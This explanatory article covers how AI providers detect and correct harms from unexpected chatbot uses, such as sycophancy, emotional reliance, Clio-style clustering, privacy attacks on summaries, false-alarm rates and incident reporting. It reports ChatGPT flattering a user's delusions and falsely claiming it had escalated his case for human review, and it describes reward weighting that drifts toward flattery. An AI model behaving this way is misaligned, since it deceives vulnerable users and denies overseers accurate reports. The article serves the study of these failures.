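# Correcting and preventing harm from unanticipated uses of AI systems

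## What is a correction loop, and why is testing before release not enough?

Developers design and test an AI system for certain uses. After its release, people find other uses, some of which harm the user or somebody else. Correcting such a harm means noticing the use, working out what in the system contributes to the harm, and changing the system or the way people come to use it. This resembles the safety monitoring of medicines, except that an AI developer can often change the product overnight for every user.

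ChatGPT is a well-documented example. OpenAI released it in late 2022 as what Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* calls a "slapdash demonstration" of an AI assistant. People asked it for help with essays and code, and later with their marriages and moods. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and which had not been a primary focus. In a February 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 10% of US adults, or about 25 million people, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, as did 20% of adults under 30. Search Engine Journal, summarising a study by OpenAI, reports that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships or personal reflection. The share of messages can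 be much smaller than the share of people because someone who asks for personal advice may use ChatGPT mostly for other things.

### Unanticipated does not mean unforeseeable

Here, OpenAI is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A hospital or bank that uses the system in its own work is a *deployer*. The *intended use* is the one the provider designed, tested and documented the system for. An *unanticipated use* is any use the provider did not plan or test for. Such a use may be harmless, as when somebody rehearses a job interview with a coding assistant.

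The definition depends on what the provider planned and tested, not on what it could have known. The EU's AI Act has a separate term for the predictable cases, *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) quotes the Act's 2021 draft, which defines it as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. "Misuse" here doesn't imply blame, and the term may cover a lonely person confiding in a general-purpose chatbot.

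Emotional use of chatbots was easy to foresee, though its scale would have been harder to predict. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned a user's statements back into questions, much as a psychotherapist might. Berry and Ciston (2024) reproduce Weizenbaum's recollection of being startled at "how quickly and how very deeply" people became involved with it. His secretary, who had watched the work for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could keep talking to it. Smithsonian Magazine notes that the habit of projecting human qualities onto a machine is now called the "Eliza effect". OpenAI had also seen signs of emotional attachment in its own product. Quartz reported in August 2024 that one user had told the GPT-4o model during early testing, "This is our last day together", and that OpenAI wanted to study how such attachments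 develop over longer periods.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm; a *near miss* could have caused harm but did not. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking a prescribed drug and the person falls ill, that is an incident, but if the person's sister intervenes in time, it is a near miss. Official definitions differ on whether to count near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident and the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" both require actual harm. California's law on frontier models mostly requires actual harm too, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A register that leaves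 out near misses loses warnings that come without anyone being harmed.

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate action so often has results that nobody planned. He named five sources of such results, and most of them fit unanticipated uses of AI systems well.

Merton's first cause of unanticipated consequences is *ignorance*, including ignorance that people could cure if they had the time and money. Khaleej Times reports that OpenAI was at one stage not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not know how common they were. *Error* is often the assumption that what worked before will work again. Software companies have learnt to look for attackers, but a sad user who means no harm does not resemble one. *Immediate interest* means wanting the first result so much that one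 neglects the later ones. After an over-agreeable update to GPT-4o, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Basic values* can have the same effect when people do what their principles require without considering the later results. OpenAI acknowledges in the same piece that even good qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

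The fifth source, the *self-defeating prediction*, fits less neatly. A public forecast changes the behaviour it describes. If a provider announced that certain phrases would bring up a crisis message, some users might avoid those phrases, and the provider's estimate of how many people needed help would be wrong. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are necessarily bad, and a provider that blocked every unplanned use would lose the good ones too.

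### Harm reduction and harm prevention

Public health has long faced the same dilemma. In the 1980s, when HIV was spreading among people who injected drugs, health workers in several European cities handed out clean needles without asking anyone to stop using drugs. This approach became known as *harm reduction*, which means limiting the damage from a use already under way without requiring that the use stop. *Harm prevention* makes harm less likely to occur or recur. Doctors divide prevention into three levels. Primary prevention, such as vaccination, acts before anyone is ill. Secondary prevention, such as screening, catches a disease early. Tertiary prevention limits the consequences of an established illness.

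For the chatbot, primary prevention would be training and testing the model before release so that it doesn't endorse a distressed person's worst thoughts. Secondary prevention would be noticing and responding to early signs of dependence or crisis in a conversation. Tertiary prevention would be getting someone who has already been harmed to human help, and keeping the chatbot from making a relapse more likely. Harm reduction can be part of all three levels. For example, a chatbot can reduce the danger without ending the conversation if it keeps talking to someone at three in the morning but declines to reinforce a delusion and suggests calling a friend.

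The argument for harm reduction depends on what people would do without it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. A flat refusal would leave them with less help. The argument against harm reduction is that a safer version of a doubtful use may attract people who would otherwise have stayed away. Needle exchanges faced the same objection, and answering it required evidence about what users actually did.

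### How a provider builds and changes a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learnt from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage. *Post-training* then shapes how it behaves towards users. OpenAI describes this as having two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process gives each response a score, called a *reward signal*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

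Training combines several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.9 for following the rules and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the rules count for 70% of the total and approval for 30%, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.62. If the weights change to 40% and 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60, and training will push the model towards flattery even though the rules are the same.

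The provider can also steer a finished model through the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Changing the system prompt is fast because it takes no retraining, but it does not change the tendencies that training produced. Changing those requires a new version of the model. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model, which can behave in ways that none of the adjustments produced alone. A provider that has kept the previous version can return to it, which is called a *rollback*.

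### The five stages of the loop

A *correction loop* is the repeated sequence of detecting a harm, tracing its cause, containing the harm, correcting the system and checking the result. Containment covers quick measures such as a rollback or a new system prompt, while correction is a lasting change to the system. In an emergency, containment comes before anyone has finished tracing the cause. The sequence repeats because people adapt to the system after each correction.

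A lasting correction can go into four places:

- the *instructions for use*, meaning the manual, usage policy, documentation and warnings, where a provider might state that the chatbot cannot replace a therapist;
- *decision support*, software that gives a professional a score or recommendation, such as a tool that ranks callers to a helpline by urgency and may need a different threshold;
- the training data, to which the provider can add examples of good answers to people in distress;
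- *online learning*, in which a system updates itself continually or in frequent rounds from its own users' data, and where the correction changes which reactions count and how much.

Anthropic's work on personal guidance is a small loop of this kind, with corrections made through the training data. Its researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% sought advice on what to do in the person's own life. An automatic classifier judged 9% of these guidance conversations sycophantic, meaning that Claude agreed too readily or praised too much, and 25% of those about relationships. Looking for the cause, the researchers found that users pushed back more often in conversations about relationships, and that across all subjects the rate of sycophancy was 18% with pushback and 9% without.

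The researchers then wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on those patterns of pushback. During training, Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a second copy of Claude graded how well they matched Anthropic's principles. To check the results, the researchers gave new models the opening of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. They presented the earlier replies as the new model's own, which makes it harder for the model to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

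The result is encouraging but narrow. Anthropic says it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data because much else changed between the two models. The account includes no containment stage. The check measured only what the model wrote, and chat transcripts cannot show whether anyone's relationship improved.

### What tests before release miss

Providers test their models before release. OpenAI described four kinds of check in its 2025 review process: *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts without real users; hands-on sessions with in-house experts; safety evaluations; and trials with a small share of users. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, probed GPT-4o over several months, and that the risks they covered included people's tendency to treat the model as human. Testing on that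 scale still leaves gaps, and more testers would only partly close them.

A fixed test covers only the uses somebody has thought of, and a general-purpose chatbot has no set list of uses. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) contrasts such chatbots with purpose-built mental-health chatbots, which typically give the user structured exercises that a tester can work through. A general model will respond to almost anything. OpenAI's launch-blocking safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but neither kind of test covers a person who asks every evening whether to leave a spouse.

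Users change too. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examines 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, donated by 300 people who had requested their ChatGPT histories under EU data-protection law. Between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o models, health topics grew by 33% and mental-health topics by 19%. The share of conversations in which the person followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. These figures rely on labelling by an AI model, and they do not describe the average customer, because every participant had to have at least 100 conversations. But such committed users are the most exposed to harm from heavy use. *Designing AI systems* (Stoimenova, 2023) describes the underlying difficulty as an interdependence of behaviour and use, in which people adapt to the system while the system learns from people. A test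 on release day can capture little of this process because it has hardly begun.

Some harms take months to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people, although the causation could run the other way, since unhappy people may also seek out AI companions. If the effect is real, it can occur without anything wrong in any single reply, so thumbs-up ratings of individual replies will not detect it. Such harm is also hard to record, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to count an incident when the damage from one model is spread over many people.

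Finally, the same words can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Anthropic gives the example of telling a user that quitting a job without a plan "sounds like the right call". That may be tolerable advice for someone with savings and a week to think but terrible for someone in a manic episode, and the model often cannot distinguish the two. Earlier turns in a conversation also matter. Anthropic found that sycophancy doubled under pushback, which a test made of single questions would have missed. Use also differs between countries. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that 59% of respondents in the United Kingdom and 49% in Spain used chatbots for emotional support. Nationality alone can hardly explain why these figures are so far above Pew's 10%, so they are safer as evidence of variation than as estimates of how many people do this.

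### What anticipation can still do

Foresight is still useful. *Harms modelling* means listing, before release, who might use or be affected by a system and how each might come to harm. Barrett and colleagues give a procedure for the first part. A team lists other beneficial uses that people might attempt and ways they might misuse the system, by accident or on purpose. It then assesses the risk of each use and decides which to forbid, control or support. Barrett and colleagues want designers, ethicists and security staff to take part, and a review at planned milestones or at least once a year. Few providers seem to go this far. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that frameworks for anticipating misuse "remain immature" and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

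Software can make the exercise easier. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built Farsight, a tool that appears beside the window where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It shows the reports in the AI Incident Database that are most similar to the developer's text. A language model then suggests possible uses, people affected and harms, which the developer can edit or add to.

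In a preliminary study for Farsight with ten Google employees, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts. In the main study, 42 participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight, and they reported that it shifted their attention from the model to end users. The study measured how well participants could identify harms, but it did not follow their products to see whether fewer harms occurred. Farsight also does not help people fix the harms.

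Rough prototypes can reveal what a list misses because they show the system to someone. Stoimenova describes a team of three students who used simple mock-ups to simulate, four times, how people would use an AI system and how it would respond. They found unintended outcomes that each of them could learn from before anyone had built the system.

Any of these methods would probably have identified the emotional use of chatbots as a risk. OpenAI says it was already researching emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of its pre-launch checks. A long list of risks also gives little idea which ones will turn out to be common. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask providers to pair the exercise with a channel, such as a web form or hotline, for users and outsiders to report misuse after release.

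## How does anyone find out about a harmful use nobody expected?

A provider can find out about an unexpected use by looking through its own records of how people use the system, or by hearing about it from someone. The records are hard to check because a popular chatbot produces far more conversations than anyone could read, and many of them are private. Reports may not come because the people who could report a harm may not recognise it as one, or may not know whom to tell.

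### Sorting conversations that nobody has read

A provider can write a filter for a harmful use it already knows about, but not for one that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this situation (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio groups conversations by topic, without anyone naming the groups in advance, and an analyst then looks through the groups for anything unexpected.

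Clio starts with a large sample of conversations. A small language model reads each one and extracts its *facets*, which are attributes such as the language, the topic or the task the user wanted done. The model has instructions to leave out private details. If a woman names her husband and their town and asks whether she should move out, the facet might be "the user wants advice on leaving a spouse".

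Clio then turns each description into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that act as coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. An algorithm called *k-means* sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, often thousands. It picks a centre point for each cluster, assigns every description to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the middle of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

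A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to leave out anything private. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or too few conversations. Another model then rates the summaries for privacy from 1 (could identify one person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes the clusters that fail. The analyst sees the rest as a map or a tree, with narrow headings under broad ones.

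To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on topics they had chosen. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. For artificial conversations on harmful topics, the figure fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to poor test material, because the model that wrote it tended to avoid harmful topics. They also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were summaries of long conversations that left out some of the topics discussed. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

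Clio has found misuse that a filter would have missed. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic removed them. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, in October 2024, its safety staff ran Clio on conversations that used it because they doubted they had thought of every risk. Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's existing filters, which wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters but missed translations of sexually explicit text.

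Rare uses are much harder to find this way. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio only picks up patterns that recur across many conversations, and that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes using the tool, now renamed Anthropic Insights, on 250,000 conversations from a single week, and reports that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of US conversations. That share of 250,000 is five conversations. Anthropic knew what to count because it already had rules about elections. If the minimum cluster size were, say, 50, five conversations about an unexpected use would not form a cluster of their own. A sample of 2.5 million would contain about 50 of them and would cost roughly $1,200 to process at the 2024 price, so money is not the main obstacle. But the clustering might still split those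 50 among larger groups that they superficially resemble.

Some kinds of use are also missing from the published studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies and Anthropic ran the data collection. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic excluded all business customers, including companies that build Claude into their own products. If nurses at a hospital start using such a product for something its makers did not intend, these studies will not show it. Anthropic does run Clio on some of that traffic for safety investigations, but otherwise the hospital has to notice the problem.

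### How private is a summary?

Clio's privacy protections matter for detection because they determine how much a provider can look at and share. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found information that could identify a person or small group in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the extracted descriptions and none of the final summaries. These figures apply to research. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. The version best suited to finding harm is therefore also the least private, which seems hard to avoid if the aim is to stop somebody.

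In *CLIOPATRA*, researchers outside Anthropic later tested the design against an imagined attacker who could add conversations to the sample and read the summaries (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026). They used a local copy of Clio, not the live service, and mixed artificial medical conversations with real ones from a public collection. An attacker who knew only a patient's age, gender and one symptom could learn the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when a summary revealed it. Fewer patients were vulnerable when the sample was large. The automatic audit, meant to catch what the other layers miss, failed to detect major leaks.

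Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it reported that testers in a separate privacy audit could not re-identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who knows a study is coming and plants conversations beforehand. Both sides may be right, since the audit is evidence only about the attackers it covered. The attack still shows that the design offers no guarantee against an outsider who can insert enough conversations. How hard that would be on the live service is still in dispute.

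*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested for a simpler danger, that a summary might quote someone directly. Mehta planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 artificial conversations and ran them through a purpose-built pipeline that, like Clio, clusters and summarises conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters containing planted strings leaked at least one. None leaked when clusters had to contain at least 25 conversations and identifying strings were automatically removed. However, the removal step included patterns written to match the planted strings, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Clio's summaries are also supposed to paraphrase, so the 50 out of 52 figure is weak evidence about Clio.

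The protection reduced the number of publishable clusters from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%, which may be the more useful finding. A new harmful use will usually begin with a few people, so a size limit is likely to remove the cluster that contains it.

### When people do read the chats

Companies also pay people to read conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents showed contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

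Project Lily is meant to improve replies, not to look for unknown harms. Still, a contractor may notice something odd that no classifier has a category for, such as a user who has begun to treat the chatbot as a dead relative. The drawback is that strangers read things people thought they were telling a machine, and someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably have no idea this happens. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

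Removing names does not solve this. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Tamkin and colleagues' figure of 10% is lower partly because they counted only information that could single out a person or small group. Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which people explicitly described themselves and used a language model to guess the demographics of the remaining 1,057 users. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify the age group of any user aged 45 or over.

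Mehta raises a further problem with published summaries, which seems to apply at least as much to human readers. People who fear exposure may stop asking about abuse, addiction or suicidal thoughts. They would then get less help, and the provider would no longer see the conversations it most needs to know about.

### Why most alarms are false

Once a provider has found and described a harmful use, it can train a classifier to look for more cases. If the use is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even when the classifier is fairly accurate, as happens in screening for rare diseases.

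Imagine a million messages, of which 0.01%, or 100, show a sign of crisis. The classifier has a *sensitivity* of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of the real cases, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes over 99% of everything else. It flags 99 of the 100 crisis messages. But it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 messages. Of the 10,098 flags in total, only 99 are right, or just under 1%. In general, if *p* is the share of real cases, the share of correct flags is

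(sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Most flags are wrong because *p* is small. To make half of them correct without losing sensitivity, the provider would need a specificity of about 99.99%.

One remedy is to check the flags again. Sidhu and colleagues describe providers using quick classifiers during the conversation and slower, more thorough ones afterwards. If a second classifier were as good as the first and its mistakes were entirely separate, it would keep about 98 of the 99 real cases and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the mistakes overlap. For example, both classifiers are likely to wrongly flag a novelist's draft of a suicide note. Human reviewers can sort out many of these cases, but this intrudes on privacy, as already described, and takes a lot of tedious work.

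A wrong flag matters much more if the provider suspends the account or calls the police than if ChatGPT only mentions a helpline. Anthropic does not take automatic action against accounts based on Clio's clusters alone, for much the same reason.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common a problem is. Anyone who counted every flag in the example as a crisis would conclude that 1% of messages showed one, a hundred times the true figure. The provider could subtract the expected false alarms, but only if it knew their rate very precisely. If it believed the rate to be 1.01% when it was really 1.00%, it would subtract slightly more flags than it had and conclude that there were no crisis messages.

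OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) should be read with this in mind. In October 2025 the company published the following estimates for ChatGPT:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
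| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These tiny shares still represent large numbers of people. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million in 2026. If the 2025 share of 0.15% still held, over 1.3 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The two columns define the suicide category differently, so one can't be meaningfully divided by the other.

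OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially, and warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on them. The categories overlap, since one person can show signs of more than one problem. Later figures may not be comparable, because the company keeps revising its definitions. OpenAI also says that catching a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false alarms, but it did not publish its detectors' error rates alongside the estimates. The figures are best taken as a rough order of magnitude, and they don't show whether ChatGPT made these people worse, helped them, or had no effect.

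### What people notice and monitors miss

Usage records cover only the conversation. If somebody stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice, the harm happens at home, and the record may show only that the user sent no more messages. The provider depends on people to report that kind of harm.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much automatic monitors miss. It examines incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to business customers. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. People also had a lower false-alarm rate, 6.6% compared with 11.0% for monitors. But engineers took longer to deal with the incidents people reported, partly because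 more of those reports went to the wrong team first.

The "people" in the 38.3% figure include Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, and most of the incidents were technical failures. Among the severe cases that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, about half involved slow or failing services and more than a third involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved a model that ran normally but produced bad output, or a content filter that misfired. These cases are the closest to harm from use, and the researchers note that users often find them. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, so the monitors may well have improved since. The records leave out any harm that neither a monitor nor a person reported, so the study cannot show how much goes unnoticed.

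People also need somewhere to report harm. In May 2025 a ChatGPT user named Allan Brooks came out of nearly a month of conversations in which ChatGPT had persuaded him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reviewed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. Brooks told ChatGPT that he wanted OpenAI to know what had happened so that it could protect others. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI. When he doubted this, it assured him that it had manually raised a flag, and a few hours later it told him that the conversation was "marked for human review" as a serious incident.

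None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not send anything to the company's staff or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. He protested and got a general message about AI models making things up, with a suggestion to click the thumbs-down button, and a third attempt went no better.

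Brooks recognised the harm, kept the evidence and wrote several times, which is more than most people would do, but there was still no sign that his report had reached anyone who could act on it. Adler adds that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts, so the records could also have revealed the problem. Another user in distress, who died that April, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler's first recommendation is to give the chatbot an accurate list of its own abilities and test whether it describes them honestly. A false promise to pass on a complaint is worse than a refusal, because the user may stop looking for another way to report the harm.

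### From single complaints to a pattern

One bad experience may be a fluke, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will receive complaints about everything. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a way to make use of complaints in bulk. People affected by a particular system report their experiences, an organisation combines the reports over time, and certain patterns in them lead to action. Dai and colleagues give four examples, of which the vaccine system exists, the hospital one comes from a study of real feedback, and the other two are imaginary:

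| System | Who reports | Who combines the reports | Pattern that leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved vaccines | Vaccinated patients | US health agencies | A side effect appears more often than its usual rate |
| A bank's loan algorithm | Loan applicants | A nonprofit organisation | One group of applicants reports harm disproportionately |
| Software that writes up medical appointments | Health workers who use it | The hospital system | A clinically important error recurs, for instance with medicines taken on a schedule |
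| ChatGPT | Its users | OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour appears on a wide scale |

Who combines the reports affects what can be done about them. A provider knows when it changed the model, can look up more data and can roll back an update, but it can also ignore the result or keep it quiet. A hospital cannot rewrite the software it bought, but it can warn its staff and press the supplier. An outside organisation can go to the newspapers or to court, though it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. Mozilla, for example, recruited volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that YouTube's algorithm had recommended a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

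Dai and colleagues also propose letting people report on behalf of others, and describe a series of events instead of a single reply. In one of their sample reports, a chatbot has spent two weeks calling the reporter's partner a "chosen one". Reports from other people seem particularly important for delusions and dependence, where the user may be the last person to notice a problem.

As far as Dai and colleagues know, no reporting system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI, so their case rests largely on examples from other fields. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and at first discussed it as a possible risk for everyone. Analysis of the combined reports later helped show that the added risk was confined to younger men, which a doctor with two or three cases could hardly have seen.

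### How drug safety finds a signal

Drug regulators usually know how many reports they have received about a medicine, but not how many people took it or how many of those fell ill without telling anyone. One common way round this is to compare reports with other reports. The *proportional reporting ratio* compares the share of one product's reports that mention a certain problem with the share for all other products. With the letters defined in the table below, it is

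PRR = (*a* / (*a* + *b*)) / (*c* / (*c* + *d*)).

Applied to chatbots, with invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Reports that a user stopped taking a prescribed medicine | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the chatbot | *a* = 20 | *b* = 380 |
| All other versions and chatbots | *c* = 100 | *d* = 9,900 |

People stopping their medicines account for 20 of 400 reports about the new version (5%) and 100 of 10,000 reports about the others (1%), a ratio of 5. Drug-safety analysts often treat a ratio of at least 2 as a *signal*, or a reason to investigate, if it is based on at least three reports and backed by a statistical test. The ratio compares shares of reports, and a share can rise because people report fewer problems of other kinds, so a ratio of 5 does not mean that the new version is five times as dangerous.

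The ratio can also fall for bad reasons. Suppose the new version is also slow, and 1,600 people write in to complain. The 20 reports of stopped medicines are now 1% of the version's 2,000 reports, so the ratio drops to 1 and the signal disappears, although nobody is any safer. An analyst who knew about the slowness could leave those complaints out, but this takes judgement, and the same judgement could be used to hide an inconvenient signal.

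Under-reporting hardly changes the ratio for a rare problem if the reporting rate is the same for every chatbot. For example, if only one in fifty people who stop a medicine reports it, *a* and *c* shrink by the same factor. Under-reporting distorts the ratio when the rate differs between chatbots. A newspaper story about one chatbot and medicines may lead its users to report cases that users of another chatbot would not have reported.

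Constant checking also produces false alarms, because an analyst who tests hundreds of problems every week will find some high ratios by chance. Dai and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit false alarms when analysts repeatedly check growing data, though these methods work best for a narrow question set in advance. For free-text complaints about problems nobody has defined yet, they suggest clustering, much as Clio does, and accept that the evidence will be less rigorous.

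### Where reports end up now

For now, reports about AI end up in several places, none of which works quite like a drug-safety system. The best known is the AI Incident Database. Its editors decide by hand whether a new report belongs to an incident already in the database, which slows the discovery of patterns. For *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), Russo, Orlando and colleagues built software that compares the meaning of the texts and ranks the most likely matches for the editors. They worked with 815 incidents from the database and 3,805 reports about them, drawn from journalism, academic work and official investigations.

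The database averages nearly five reports per incident, but the count for any one incident probably reflects press interest more than the amount of harm. One entry concerns a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 Amazon workers in hospital. The press covers accidents like that, but not a thousand people gradually seeing less of their friends. The OECD's monitor has the same bias, since it gathers its incidents from the news.

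Incident databases can help identify unexpected uses because they record what people and institutions did with a system, even if the system worked as designed. Dai and colleagues mention an entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software, which no test of the software would have revealed. But the databases cover every kind of AI, so they rarely hold enough reports about one system to show how it behaves.

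*Flaw disclosure* is a more precise method, in which a researcher or skilled user finds a fault and reports it to the provider, sometimes for a reward. It works well for faults that someone can reproduce, which the provider usually fixes one by one. It works poorly for Brooks's case, because the fault lay in how a conversation developed over a month, and he was in no state to write a technical report until it was over.

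Social media is faster than either. When OpenAI released its over-agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025, users posted their conversations, others recognised the behaviour, and likes and reposts provided a rough count of the complaints. Dai and colleagues argue that the problem suited social media because it affected almost everyone, anyone could reproduce it, and the results were often funny or outrageous. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Those accounts were longer, sadder and harder to verify, and they brought no comparably quick response. The underlying problem was also harder to fix, so publicity can't fully explain the difference in response.

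Someone who reads public posts systematically can still learn a great deal. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in which posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. They say an observer could have discovered this almost as it happened, nearly a year before the sycophantic update and without access to private conversations. But the posts could not show how many people used ChatGPT in this way, because people who post about ChatGPT are not typical of people who use it.

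All of these channels miss people who never report a harm because they do not know that they can, find the form too long, are ashamed, or do not connect the harm with the chatbot. Open reporting also attracts people who want to damage a product, as happens with online reviews. Near misses are especially likely to go unreported because nobody was injured. Aviation has long collected reports of them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

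Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's new law on frontier models, which requires developers to report serious incidents, gives some developers an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest. They also point out that developers see little of how people use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer may have no usage records to search, and reports from users and from the companies that deploy the model become the main source of information.

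If the provider holds the records, it also knows how many conversations took place, which outside observers don't. Twenty reports of people stopping their medicines suggest a much higher rate of harm if the new version has had 10,000 conversations about medicines than if it has had ten million. Dai and colleagues note that a provider can quickly gather more data around a cluster of reports, and it knows whether the reports began after an update. Its analysts can also learn from the reports what to search for. In Brooks's case, a support agent would have had to recognise his email as a report of harm, and analysts would then have had to search for other conversations in which ChatGPT was telling somebody that the fate of the world depended on them.

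## How is a harm traced to its cause?

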